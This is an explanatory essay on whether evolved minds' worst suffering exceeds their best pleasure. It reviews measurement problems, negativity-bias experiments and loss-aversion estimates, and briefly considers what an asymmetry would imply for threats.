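# Whether the worst suffering outweighs the best pleasure in evolved minds, and what that implies for threats

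## What it means for suffering to outweigh pleasure

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Pleasure has positive valence, pain and misery have negative valence, and much of waking life is near the middle. Many people believe that natural selection has made the worst pain a human or other animal can feel stronger than the best pleasure it can feel. This belief appears in psychology, ethics, debates about animal welfare, and recent arguments about what might happen if a future agent could make others suffer at will.

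Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, states the usual form of the belief, which is that the strongest bad experiences in an organism's life tend to exceed the strongest good ones. He adds that most people know of no single happy event for which they would accept torture of the same length. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the evolutionary explanation that the worst single event prevents an organism from having any more offspring, while the best gives it a chance at one pregnancy or a quick rise in status.

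People who say that suffering outweighs pleasure may mean any of five things:

- The worst states are more intense than the best ones. Burning to death lies further from neutral than any orgasm or drug high.
- Bad states come more often or last longer. Many people live with chronic pain, and nobody lives with chronic pleasure.
- Bad events have more effect on behaviour and memory. A guest broods for a week over one insult and has forgotten ten compliments by morning.
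- Losses weigh more in choices. A man turns down a coin toss that would pay him 100 dollars on heads and cost him 100 on tails.
- Suffering matters more morally. A doctor with a free hour feels bound to ease a stranger's headache, and feels no such duty to give a contented stranger an equally strong pleasure.

The intensity asymmetry is the claim that the worst suffering is more intense than the best pleasure. Psychologists use the term negativity bias for the stronger effect of bad events, and economists use loss aversion for the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains when making choices. The philosopher David Benatar remarks that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure, a point that *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison, 2018) repeats. This remark is about how long the two states last, not how intense they get.

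Any of the five can be true while another is false. A woman who lives eighty contented years may have one hour of agony many times stronger than her best hour, yet bad states are rare in her life. The reverse is true of a man who has a dull ache every day and a few nights of ecstasy. How well people remember a feeling can also differ from how strong it was. Tomasik says he cannot call back how awful his own worst suffering felt, while a child may remember for life a stove that hurt only a little. Choices don't always match feelings either. In Tomasik's example, a person who injects a drug with a needle that may carry HIV accepts more expected suffering than the drug gives pleasure. And the man who refuses the coin toss might hardly feel the loss of 100 dollars if it happened.

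Moral weight is the easiest of the five to confuse with intensity, and Tomasik wrote his essay largely to distinguish the two. He thinks that some possible mind could have pleasures as strong as the strongest pains, but he still gives priority to preventing suffering. He imagines a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the bliss roughly as strong as the torture, and finds it obvious that nobody should press it. He acknowledges that people might refuse for other reasons, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes or of actively causing harm. The reverse position is just as coherent. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave equal weight to pleasure and pain of equal intensity, and a follower of his could accept that torture is far stronger than any joy while still counting each unit of either equally.

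Mathison further divides the moral claim into three: that the duty to prevent suffering is stronger than the duty to create happiness, that suffering is worse for the world than equally intense happiness is good, and that suffering is worse for the person who has it than equally intense happiness is good for them. He defends the third and takes no side on the other two. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument, from general principles for comparing populations, that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. That conclusion doesn't settle how intense the best pleasures are. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* uses separate numbers for value and fact. The N-ratio describes how a person weighs goods against bads, and the E-ratio describes the balance of bads to goods that the person expects.

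### Intensity and the hedonic zero

Intensity is how good or bad an experience feels at a given moment, regardless of how long it lasts or how much it matters morally. Intensity also differs from the strength of a sensation. In the 1998 philosophy dissertation *Hedonic Value*, Rachels warns that people may think philosophy gives weaker pleasure than skydiving when only its sensations are weaker.

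The hedonic zero is the point at which an experience is neither good nor bad. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* quotes the philosopher Murat Aydede's summary of a common picture, in which pleasure and pain form a single line and both fade to indifference in the middle. Rachels defines the zero more practically, as the state that seems neither better nor worse than unconsciousness.

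Whether suffering outweighs pleasure can depend on where the zero of valence lies. Tomasik describes a very simple agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that it lives through four moments with rewards of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and that its valence at each moment is the reward minus the number that marks the zero.

| Reward | Valence with zero at 0.5 | Valence with zero at 1 |
|---|---|---|
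| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0 | −2.0 |

This life is balanced if the zero is at 0.5, because its good moments exactly offset its bad ones, but it is nothing but suffering if the zero is at 1. The choice of zero also changes how far the best and worst possible states are from neutral. With the zero at 0.5, they are at +0.5 and −0.5, which is symmetric. With the zero at 1, they are at 0 and −1. With the zero at 0.2, they are at +0.8 and −0.2, so the best state is four times as far from neutral as the worst.

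The agent's choices between lives of equal length do not reveal which zero is correct, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the ranking of those lives unchanged. Rachels's comparison with unconsciousness does reveal it. If the agent would rather be unconscious for an hour than spend it at a reward of 0.4, purely because of how the hour would feel, then 0.4 is below zero. Few creatures ever face a choice that isolates this preference, because death ends feeling but also brings fear and the loss of a future.

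### A common unit

Part of the case for the intensity asymmetry does not depend on numbers. Mathison observes that an hour's massage is nice but at some point more of it stops being pleasant, whereas each extra burning match held to the skin adds pain. He presents this limit on pleasure as an empirical fact about humans and allows that other creatures might not have it. The observation is evidence that pleasure has a limit, but weaker evidence that this limit is closer to neutral than the worst pain is. To support the second claim, Mathison asks readers to try to imagine a pleasure as intense as the pain of torture and notice that they can't. He concedes that this might reflect a limit of imagination.

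Comparing the sizes of suffering and pleasure requires a unit that applies to both. The reward agent has one, because a single number records both its good and bad moments. Nobody has found such a number in humans. Suppose that a woman's worst pain is a thousand times as strong as a pinprick and her best pleasure is a hundred times as strong as a sip of tea. We still can't tell which is further from zero unless we know how many sips of tea match a pinprick. In an essay on measuring happiness and suffering, the philosopher Knutsson (2016) argues that talk of sums across people requires even more. It requires a single scale with meaningful ratios, like those of length, on which Ann's suffering can be twice Ben's happiness. He notes that most economists reject that kind of measurement. Comparing the peaks of a single mind doesn't require matching Ann's feelings with Ben's, but it still requires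 one scale for both suffering and pleasure.

One way to measure suffering and pleasure in the same unit is to ask people to rate them. Triage nurses ask patients to rate their pain from one to ten, and that scale can be extended to run from −10 for the worst pain imaginable to +10 for the best pleasure. This assumes that a step on the negative half is as large as a step on the positive half, but Mathison thinks the negative step is probably larger. If the worst pain is stronger than the best pleasure, people who rate them −10 and +10 are using larger steps for pain, so their ratings hide the asymmetry at the extremes, where it is greatest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy add in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* that the common 0–10 scales implicitly limit the strongest experiences to ten times the mildest, and they propose that the true range may be far wider.

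Suffering and pleasure can also be compared by the trade-offs a person would accept. Derek Parfit, whom Knutsson quotes, called a pleasure greater than a pain if a person has reason to choose both over neither, as a climber might endure intense cold for the view from a summit. Rachels describes a procedure for turning such judgements into numbers. Suppose someone in horrible agony feels better at a constant rate until she reaches intense pleasure. The moment that seems no better or worse than unconsciousness is 0, her state five seconds later is 1, her state five seconds earlier is −1, and so on in both directions. To check that the rate was constant, we ask whether we are indifferent between a stretch of time at 0 and the same stretch split evenly between 1 and −1, then between 2 and −2, and so on.

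Measuring suffering against pleasure by trade-offs assumes that choices track feelings and that the person choosing can speak for the person who will suffer. Tomasik doubts both assumptions. Someone in extreme agony may be ready to give up all future pleasure to make it stop, and someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to make it continue, so the trade-off a person accepts depends on when they are asked. Rachels finds it hard to see how anyone could grasp what a −21 feels like. He also believes that a year of agony is worse than a mild pain of any finite length, a result that no method that multiplies intensity by duration can reproduce.

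The remaining approach is to count the smallest increments of pleasure a person can perceive, as the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö later refined the idea to include steps too small to notice directly. If someone cannot tell state A from B, or B from C, but finds C worse than A, then B lies between them. Such counts assume that every step contains the same amount of feeling. Knutsson objects that one person may perceive twice as many degrees of displeasure as another because he discriminates more finely, without suffering twice as much. Tännsjö accepts that his count favours greater sensibility, and replies that it should if pleasure and displeasure are what matter.

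Researchers could also count neural activity, using an instrument like the one Edgeworth called a hedonimeter. But they would already need to know how much pleasure or pain each brain process amounts to, which, as Knutsson points out following Lars Bergström, is what the instrument was meant to reveal. Counting pleasure per joule, as people do in debates about minds someone might design, has the same problem. Ratings, trade-offs and counts go wrong in different ways, so an asymmetry that shows up under all three deserves more trust than one that shows up under only one.

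In a companion essay, Knutsson (2016) raises the more general worry that judgements of magnitude may already contain judgements of value. If two people look at the same sufferer, the one who thinks that suffering matters more will call it more severe. On that view, the intensity asymmetry and the moral claim cannot be clearly separated, and it makes little sense to ask which of them is true. Mathison, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, answers that intensity has an effect we can observe without judging value, because pleasures and pains of similar strength take up a similar share of attention. That is a fair test for moderate experiences, but it fails at the extremes, because torture and ecstasy may both fill attention completely and the test could not then rank them.

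### From unequal peaks to threats

The argument linking this question to threats has several steps. In evolved minds, the worst states lie further from neutral than the best. The same holds in whatever minds a future agent could harm, including designed ones. A given quantity of resources therefore produces more suffering than happiness. This gives threats of harm more force, because a threatener can put a great deal at stake for the target with few resources. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, makes the last part of this argument. It says that if some bads take far fewer resources to create than the goods that would compensate for them, then even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats against targets who did not give in could wipe out most of the value of the future. The essay acknowledges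 that it does not examine threats in depth. It also notes that a target who gives suffering extra moral weight has more to lose from a threat of suffering, even if the worst and best states are equally far from neutral. Each step in the argument can fail while the others hold, so each needs separate examination. For instance, the worst states might lie further from neutral than the best in humans but not in a designed mind.

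## Experiments on whether bad events affect people more than good ones

Psychologists have compared good and bad events in diaries, marriages, classrooms and job interviews, and in most of these comparisons the bad events had more effect. This negativity bias differs from the intensity asymmetry, but it may be evidence for it, because a feeling further from neutral should, other things being equal, have more effect.

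The most cited review is *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001). Baumeister and colleagues claim that bad events have larger, more consistent, more varied or longer-lasting effects than good events of the same kind. For example, they claim that losing a friend affects someone more than gaining one. They looked for evidence in close relationships, emotion, learning, child development, memory, stereotypes, first impressions, self-image, reactions to feedback, and health. Because many good events can outweigh one bad one, they do not conclude that life is miserable.

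The authors could not run a systematic search on words as common as "good" and "bad", so they emailed the members of a society of social psychologists, started from the roughly 100 replies, and went field by field looking for studies that compared good with bad. They put breadth ahead of strong evidence in any single field and did not pool the results into an average. The review therefore shows that the pattern appears in many fields, but not how large it is.

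### Moods, marriages, marbles and job interviews

In a diary study by David, Green, Martin and Suls (1997), bad events predicted bad mood about as strongly as good events predicted good mood. Bad events also predicted less good mood, but good events did not predict less bad mood. For example, a quarrel might make someone both irritated and less cheerful, while a compliment might make her more cheerful but no less irritated. Sheldon, Ryan and Reis (1996) found that people's well-being was likely to be lower the day after a bad day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Baumeister and colleagues value diary studies because they cover everything that happened in a day, not only events a researcher picked. But the researchers did not assign the events at random, and two bad days in a row could have the same cause, such as a cold.

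Studies of marriage have more striking results but the same weakness. Wills, Weiss and Patterson (1974) asked spouses to report daily for two weeks on their partner's behaviour and their own satisfaction. Displeasing behaviour accounted for 65 percent of the variation in satisfaction that the researchers could explain, and pleasing behaviour for 25 percent, even though the spouses did about three times as many pleasing things. These percentages show how closely satisfaction moved with each kind of behaviour, not whether an unkind act felt worse than a kind act felt good, and an unhappy spouse may notice or provoke more unkindness. Huston and colleagues (2001) followed couples for more than a decade. Those who later divorced had shown more negativity and distress early in the marriage than those who stayed happily together, but the two groups had not differed significantly in love and affection.

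The psychologist John Gottman proposes that a relationship will probably fail unless good interactions outnumber bad ones by at least five to one. Baumeister and colleagues take this as evidence that bad events are on average five times as powerful as good ones, at least between partners. The ratio could equally mean that a typical quarrel is a bigger event than a typical kindness.

Learning experiments often compare rewards and punishments that can't be measured on the same scale, such as food pellets and electric shocks. Costantini and Hoving (1973) avoided this problem by using marbles for both. Some children started with an empty container and won marbles for doing well. Others started with a full one and lost marbles for doing badly, with the same number at stake. The children had to walk along a board as slowly as possible, and to wait as long as possible before telling the experimenter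 that they had found a matching pair of animals. On both tasks, the children who could lose marbles held back longer.

Tindall and Ratliff (1974) ran a larger experiment, with 540 schoolchildren aged roughly six to fourteen, but didn't match reward and punishment in this way. One group received a token for each correct answer, another heard a loud noise after each wrong answer, and another got both. The children who heard only the noise did best. Yet the children who got both did not do significantly better than those who got only tokens, which is odd if the noise simply improved learning more than the tokens did.

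The evidence on first impressions is older and in some ways better. Anderson (1965) gave people lists of personality traits and asked them to rate the person described. Using existing ratings of how favourable each trait was, he chose good and bad traits that were equally far from neutral. Lists of only bad traits produced ratings further below the midpoint than lists of only good traits produced above it. When a list mixed the two, the bad traits lowered the rating by more than an average would predict, which was a problem for the averaging model Anderson was trying to support.

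Bolster and Springbett (1961) measured how much information it took to change a job interviewer's mind. Interviewers who leaned towards hiring switched to rejection after an average of 3.8 unfavourable facts, while those who leaned towards rejection needed 8.8 favourable facts to switch. Ordinary caution could explain this difference without any asymmetry in feeling, since, as Baumeister and colleagues note, hiring a bad employee may cost a firm more than turning away a good one.

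Baumeister and colleagues hoped to find a field in which good events consistently had more effect, because exceptions would have helped them build a more detailed theory, but they report that they found none. The closest was people's general optimism about the future, but people deciding about a specific, imminent event often seem keener to avoid a bad outcome than to secure a good one. Some studies of memory also found the reverse pattern. Walker, Vogl and Thompson (1997) had people rate events in their own lives when they happened, and again after three months, a year and four and a half years. The emotional intensity of the memories faded faster for bad events than for good ones. Baumeister and colleagues attribute such findings to the effort people make to suppress bad memories, and they count that effort as further evidence of the power of bad events, though they would also have counted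 it as evidence if bad memories had faded more slowly.

### Four forms of negativity bias

In the same year, Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, sorted the findings into four forms:

- Negative potency. A bad event has more effect than a good event of the same objective size. In American presidential elections, an economic downturn costs the party in power votes, while an upturn of the same kind gains it almost none.
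- Steeper negative gradients. Bad events grow worse on approach faster than good events grow better. Rats in an alley pull harder towards food and harder away from a shock as they get closer to it, and the pull away from the shock rises more steeply.
- Negativity dominance. A mixture of good and bad is worse than the sum of its parts. A cockroach that briefly touches a delicious meal ruins it, and no food is good enough to make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it.
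- Negative differentiation. People make finer distinctions among bad things. Rozin and Royzman list 31 English words for kinds of pain, such as "throbbing" and "stabbing", and 14 for kinds of pleasure.

They consider dominance the most robust of these, and it is the one least connected to intensity. In their example, a person judges losing 100 dollars to be exactly as bad as winning 150 dollars is good, so the two feelings should cancel. If she loses 100 dollars and wins 150 on the same day and ends up unhappy, that is dominance. A researcher who tests for dominance starts by matching the two feelings in strength, so the result can't show whether bad or good feelings can be stronger.

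The other forms also have explanations that do not involve stronger feelings. Neal Miller, who wrote about the rat experiments in the 1940s, thought that the gradients differed because a shock comes from outside the animal and hunger from inside. A rat is about as hungry at the far end of the alley as it is near the food, but its fear depends on how close it is to the shock. There is a little evidence that the gradients differ in people too. Rozin and Royzman asked volunteers to rate a combination of one good and one bad event due on the same day. The volunteers rated it more negatively if the day was tomorrow than if it was a month away. People may have more words for pain because bad situations call for more kinds of response (fighting, fleeing, freezing, slowly backing off) than good ones, which mostly call for approach. Patients also have a practical reason to tell a doctor whether a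 pain burns or throbs, whereas pleasures don't need diagnosis.

A fifth form would be that people adapt less to bad events than to good ones. The famous evidence is a 1978 study in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents about a year after the event. The winners were no happier than a comparison group, and the accident victims were less happy. Rozin and Royzman leave this form out for lack of evidence. Baumeister and colleagues cite the study but concede that nobody can show that winning a lottery is as large an event as becoming paralysed.

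### Bad events as better information

A rival account, developed by Guido Peeters and his colleagues among others, holds that bad events get more attention because they are more informative. Bad events are rarer than good ones in most lives, and in information theory an event with probability *p* carries −log₂(*p*) bits, so rarer events carry more information. If nine of every ten remarks that a man hears at work are kind, a kind remark carries about 0.15 bits and an unkind one about 3.3. The gap widens if the unkind remarks are more varied. For example, if they come in five equally common sorts and the kind ones are all alike, each unkind remark carries about 5.6 bits. A man who divided his attention in proportion to information would dwell on the insults even if insults and compliments felt equally strong.

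Skowronski and Carlston (1989) apply the same idea to first impressions. Liars often tell the truth, but honest people hardly ever lie, so one lie is stronger evidence about a person than one true statement. The reverse holds for ability. Clever people sometimes do stupid things, but stupid people never do brilliant things, so one brilliant act is stronger evidence than one foolish one. In their experiments, dishonest acts influenced judgements more than honest ones, and intelligent acts more than stupid ones. This reversal is hard to explain if bad acts have more influence simply because they are bad.

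Skowronski and Carlston had mostly asked people to predict how someone would behave in future. The reversal did not appear when Martijn and colleagues (1992) asked instead for overall impressions of people who were, for example, incorruptible but stupid, or clever but corrupt. Participants rated every combination that contained a bad trait lower than the average of its parts, whether the bad trait concerned morals or ability.

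Other researchers have tried to separate badness from surprise. Abele (1985) varied both whether an event was good or bad and whether people expected it. Unexpected events and bad events each prompted more thought, and badness had about the same effect whether or not the event was expected. Pratto and John (1991) showed people words for personality traits in coloured ink and asked them to name the colour as quickly as possible. People took longer when the word named a bad trait, apparently because its meaning distracted them, and they were later twice as likely to remember the bad words. Changing the proportion of good and bad words in the list made no significant difference. These experiments control well for surprise created by the experiment itself, but they can't remove the expectations people bring with them. Someone who has met few sadists may still find the word "sadistic" striking,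 even in a list with many other bad traits.

Rozin and Royzman doubt that rarity fully explains why bad events affect people more than good ones, and their main example comes from moral judgement. Heroic acts are about as rare and revealing as murders. But when they asked a few hundred psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save, risking his own each time, to be forgiven for one killing, the median answer was 25. This suggests that the difference isn't only due to how informative the acts are, though the answer may reflect a view about guilt and not a reaction to how bad anything feels.

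Rarity might also change feelings, not only attention. People judge events partly against what they are used to, so if most of a person's experiences are good, the point that feels neutral to her should drift upwards. As in Tomasik's example of the reward agent, moving the zero up would put the worst events further from neutral and the best ones closer to it. Rozin and Royzman offer this as one source of negative potency, and it would be an asymmetry of feeling in the sense that matters here. But it would depend on the person's history, since someone used to a bad life would have a lower neutral point, and good events would lie further from it. Similarly, Baumeister and colleagues, whose data come mostly from Americans and Western Europeans, allow that in harsh and desperate times good events might be the ones that stand out.

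### Whether the findings form one phenomenon

In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, the philosopher Corns (2018) argues that researchers should reject the general claim that bad is stronger than good, because nobody has said clearly enough which results would confirm or refute it. Baumeister and colleagues use "strong" for the intensity of an emotion, the length of an effect, the speed of learning, time spent thinking, accuracy in predicting divorce, and much else. An effect can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Corns also finds that opposite results are sometimes used to support the same conclusion. For example, thinking longer about bad information and deciding faster because of it both count as signs of its strength.

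That last example supports Corns less than it seems to. In the experiment on quick decisions, people judged whether an actor suited a likeable role, and they rejected him after fewer facts if the facts were unflattering. A person can study each unflattering fact for longer and still need fewer of them. The treatment of memory is a better case for Corns, because there either result does seem to count as support.

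The words "good" and "bad" are also ambiguous. Corns describes a scholar reading a colleague's careful criticism of her draft, which is both unpleasant and useful, and asks whether the experience is good or bad. She adds that researchers switch between calling an event bad and calling a feeling bad. In one experiment that Baumeister and colleagues cite, people drank an unfamiliar flavour mixed with either something foul or sugar. After about 12 tries, they had come to dislike the flavour paired with the foul substance but had not come to like the one paired with sugar. Baumeister and colleagues describe the sugar as pleasant, but according to Corns, the participants said the sweet mixture tasted unpleasant. If so, the experimenters had compared two unpleasant tastes.

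Her most damaging objection is that a fair test needs a good thing and a bad thing of equal magnitude, and without an independent way to measure magnitude, researchers can always explain a difference in effect by saying that the bad thing was bigger. Peeters and his colleague Czapinski had already warned that a stronger reaction to a more intense stimulus would be a trivial intensity effect and not a true negativity effect. But that intensity effect is the one that matters for whether the worst suffering outweighs the best pleasure. Psychologists who study negativity bias properly try to hold intensity constant, which removes the difference that the intensity asymmetry is about.

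Farsides (2020) interviewed Baumeister in *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* and raised several of these points. Baumeister answered that people sort almost everything into good or bad within half a second, even though philosophers have trouble defining the terms. He agreed that the good and bad events being compared must be the same size, and said that the best studies ensure this. Besides the marbles, he pointed to studies in which people gain or lose the same amount of money, and to an experiment in which teachers could earn the same bonus for the same improvement by their pupils, but some received it in advance and had to pay it back if the pupils fell short. He said that several researchers had contacted him since 2001 hoping to find a real exception, but none had turned up.

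These examples answer the objection that nobody has matched good events with bad ones, but they match them only by the number of marbles or dollars. A child who loses a marble may feel it more than a child who wins one, or she may feel it equally and try harder to keep what she has. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and studies of loss aversion have the same ambiguity.

Farsides also asked about the many psychological findings that other researchers have failed to reproduce. Baumeister thinks that critics exaggerate the problem. He argued that if the results were due to chance, as many studies would have found good to be stronger as found the opposite, and that researchers had no political motive to prefer one answer. He added that many of the studies were not designed to compare good with bad, and that he would have preferred a symmetrical result in his own experiments on rejection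 and acceptance. This is a reasonable defence against chance, but a weaker one against a flaw that the studies share. If experimenters tend to pick insults that are harsher than their compliments are warm, every study will be biased towards finding bad stronger, and agreement among the studies will not correct that bias.

Corns suggests that researchers replace the general claim with narrower, testable ones, for example that unpleasant states take up more attention than pleasant ones, or that people remember harmful events better than beneficial ones. Rozin and Royzman are closer to her than to Baumeister on this, since they also believe that negativity bias involves more than one phenomenon and doubt that one theory will explain it. They and Corns disagree mostly about whether the shared label helps. Corns thinks many of the individual findings will turn out to be effects of information,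 expectation, or the importance of some events, but the controls by Abele and by Pratto and John suggest that these factors won't explain all of them.

### Good days outnumber bad ones

People report being in a good mood much more often than a bad one, and Baumeister and colleagues accept that ample data show most people are fairly happy. Thomas and Diener (1990) compared people's records of their feelings, made in diaries and at sampled moments of the day, with their later estimates. Looking back, people underestimated how often they had felt good, but not how often they had felt bad. So people who judge their lives from memory may think them worse than they were. Bad memories fade faster, which would have the opposite effect, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

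The same preference for the mildly positive appears outside surveys. Boucher and Osgood (1969) studied 13 languages and concluded that people everywhere use positive words more often than negative ones. John Cacioppo and his colleagues describe a "positivity offset", a tendency to treat nearly neutral things as slightly good. Animals and people with this tendency will explore a new place instead of avoiding it, which is useful if most new places are harmless.

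Bad states can therefore be both stronger and rarer, and a life that contains them can still be good on balance. If 90 of a week's 100 waking hours are at +1 and ten are at −4, the bad hours are four times as far from neutral, but the week sums to +50. Baumeister's rule of thumb is that it takes about four good things to overcome one bad thing, and he and his colleagues think that good prevails in most lives because good things outnumber bad ones. It is a question for evolutionary theory why the stronger states would be rarer.

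However, the figures on everyday happiness cover ordinary days, so they include very few of the worst moments. People in severe pain, such as those passing a kidney stone, are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

### From effects to peaks

The experiments are good evidence that bad events often take more attention and count for more in judgements of people. The evidence on memory is mixed. None of the experiments measures how far the worst and best feelings lie from neutral, and a difference in effects can't settle that. In Esses and Zanna (1995), participants wrote about events in their own lives to put them in a good, neutral or bad mood. They then rated their moods, and the averages were 1.79, 0.69 and −0.49. The good-mood average was 1.10 above the neutral group's, and the bad-mood average was 1.18 below it. Yet only the bad mood changed the stereotypes that participants expressed about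 other ethnic groups. Since moods of about the same intensity can differ this much in their effects, a larger effect does not show that a feeling was more intense.

Some researchers have studied bodily reactions, which might seem to reflect feelings more directly. Gilbert, Fridlund and Sabini (1987) filmed people's faces as they smelled odours alone, and viewers of the films identified the unpleasant odours most accurately. But facial expressions also signal to others, and a foul smell may produce a stronger expression because warning people is more urgent than recommending a pleasant smell, even if the feeling is no stronger. Shelley Taylor concluded in 1991 that bad events generally cause more physical arousal than good ones, but she admitted that the evidence was not convincing, because few researchers had compared the two directly and it is hard to match good events with bad ones.

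Cacioppo's group proposes that responses to weak events lean positive, but that the response to bad events rises faster as events get stronger. Suppose the response to a good event of strength *x* is 1 + *x*, and the response to a bad one is 2*x*. At a strength of 0.5, the response to the good event is larger, by 1.5 to 1. At a strength of 1 the two are equal, and at 10 the response to the bad event is larger, by 20 to 11. Whether the worst feeling exceeds the best also depends on the strongest event of each kind that a body can register. If the limit is 10 for bad events and 25 for good ones, the peak responses are 20 and 26, and the best feeling is stronger than the worst. To find these limits, researchers would have to study people at the extremes, but the experiments on negativity bias use marbles, smells and lists of adjectives.

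Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) found that people overestimate how much events will affect them, and more so for bad events than for good ones. People asked to compare an imagined torture with an imagined ecstasy may therefore exaggerate the torture more than the ecstasy.

Baumeister and colleagues come closest to comparing the most intense good and bad experiences when they discuss trauma. A single episode of abuse or violence can harm a person's health, relationships and enjoyment of sex for years, and they know of no single good experience that does comparable good. They acknowledge that psychologists may have failed to study such experiences, and Corns suggests that epiphanies and revelations might qualify. Even if nothing qualifies, this is evidence about how long an event's effects last, not how intense the experience is. Childbirth can be agonising and leave no lasting harm, while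 a man who feels only numb on the day his brother dies may take ten years to recover.

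## Choices between gains and losses

Economists measure loss aversion with a number, lambda. At a lambda of 1, a loss weighs the same as an equal gain, and at 2 it weighs double. Researchers disagree about how large lambda is. Even a lambda of 2 would not prove that bad things feel twice as bad as good things feel good, because people can refuse a fair bet for reasons that have little to do with how losing would feel.

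### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made loss aversion famous in 1979 with prospect theory, a description of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people don't compare the total wealth that each option would leave them with. They compare each outcome with a reference point, often what they have now, and treat it as a gain or a loss. A value function then converts the size of the gain or loss into its weight in the choice. In the form that Tversky and Kahneman gave it in 1992, the value *v* of an outcome *x* is:

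- *v*(*x*) = *x*ᵅ if *x* is a gain
- *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)ᵝ if *x* is a loss, where −*x* is the size of the loss

The exponents alpha and beta determine how the curve bends. If they are below 1, each further dollar counts for a little less than the one before, so increasing a loss from 1,000 to 1,100 dollars matters less than increasing it from nothing to 100. Lambda multiplies the value of every loss by the same factor.

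With no curvature (alpha and beta both equal to 1), a person with a lambda of 2.25 would accept a coin toss that loses 100 dollars on tails only if heads paid more than 225 dollars. With a lambda of 1.07, heads would have to pay more than 107 dollars. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both alpha and beta at 0.88, and with that curvature a person with a lambda of 2.25 would need about 251 dollars.

In prospect theory people may also give a probability too much or too little weight. This makes no difference on a fair coin, as long as they weight a half chance of winning and a half chance of losing the same way. Researchers can estimate lambda only from bets that mix gains with losses, because when two bets can only lose money, lambda multiplies the value of both and can't change which is better.

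### Estimates from 2.25 to 1.07

Tversky and Kahneman's estimate came from 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who answered questions about lotteries without real money at stake. The median lambda was 2.25. Tversky and Kahneman did not report the average or how much the students differed, but economists who model stock prices still use the median.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, gathered 607 estimates from 150 papers, covering laboratory experiments, surveys, stock prices, television game shows and, in one case, monkeys. They gave less weight to imprecise estimates and adjusted for some papers contributing dozens of estimates. The average lambda was 1.955. The journal version (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reported the same average, with a 95 percent probability that the true average lies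 between 1.820 and 2.102.

Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart used stricter criteria in *A meta-analysis of loss aversion in risky contexts*. They included only published experiments on mixed bets whose original data they could get, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles, and fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them. The average loss aversion estimate was 1.31. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) point out in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that only six of the 19 data sets showed statistically significant loss aversion.

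Yechiam and Zeif's *Loss aversion is not robust* (2025) reanalyzed the Brown data, looking at lotteries in which the gains and losses were equal in size and the questions were not ordered by size. Yechiam and Tarabeih's *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) reports the resulting lambda as 1.07, too close to 1 to count as evidence of loss aversion.

| Analysis | Data | Method | Lambda | Prize that balances a loss of 100, without curvature |
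|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | 25 graduate students | Median student, hypothetical lotteries | 2.25 | 225 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 papers | Average weighted by precision | 1.955 | 196 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 19 estimates from 17 articles | One model fitted to the original data | 1.31 | 131 |
| Yechiam and Zeif (2025) | Part of the Brown data | Only lotteries with equal gains and losses in no set order | 1.07 | 107 |

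These summaries all cover people who differ a lot. Chapman and colleagues (2024) classified about a quarter of college-aged laboratory participants as gain-seeking, meaning they gave more weight to gains than to losses, and found that such people were more common outside that group.

An average of ratios can also mislead. If a woman gives losses twice the weight of gains, her lambda is 2, and if her brother does the reverse, his is 0.5. Together they are neutral, but their average lambda is 1.25. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both a mean and a median for the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people with very high lambdas raised the means.

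### Why the estimates differ

Many experimenters estimate lambda by holding the prize fixed, raising the possible loss step by step, and noting where the participant starts to refuse. In a study by Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann (2020), people could bet on a coin toss to win 100 dollars or lose 10, 25, 50 or 100. Someone who refused all four bets got a lambda of at least 10, but nobody could show much preference for gains, because no loss was larger than the prize. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that random answers would give an average lambda of 3.47.

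The order of the bets also affects lambda. Zeif and Yechiam repeated one of the lists, with a prize of 6 dollars, with 400 people online. Lambda averaged 1.59 among those who saw the losses in rising order and 1.32 among those who saw the same bets shuffled. When losses rise steadily, some people may treat the list as a multiple-choice test and accept only the best bet.

They then removed the imbalance by keeping the prize at 6 dollars and offering losses of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 dollars in random order. Of the people offered this list, 50.7 percent accepted the toss to win or lose 6 dollars, compared with 22.8 percent on the original list. People were more reluctant when the bets were larger. In a further experiment, 64 percent took a toss for 10 dollars, 50 percent took one for 20, and 35 percent took one for 40. About a third took one for 100 dollars. The average lambda was 1.16 when losses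 centred on 40 dollars and about 1.54 for sums around 100.

These experiments have weaknesses too. Most of the bets were hypothetical. When Zeif and Yechiam did use real money, 68.5 percent of people took the 6-dollar toss, but any loss came out of 8 dollars the experimenters had just given them, and people may risk such money more readily than their own. Zeif and Yechiam also assign each person the lowest lambda that fits the person's answers. Someone who accepts a possible loss of 6 dollars but refuses one of 7 gets 6/7, or 0.86, although any lambda from 0.86 to 1 fits. The share of people who accept an equal bet doesn't depend on this choice, so it is better evidence, and it shows no loss aversion for sums up to 20 dollars.

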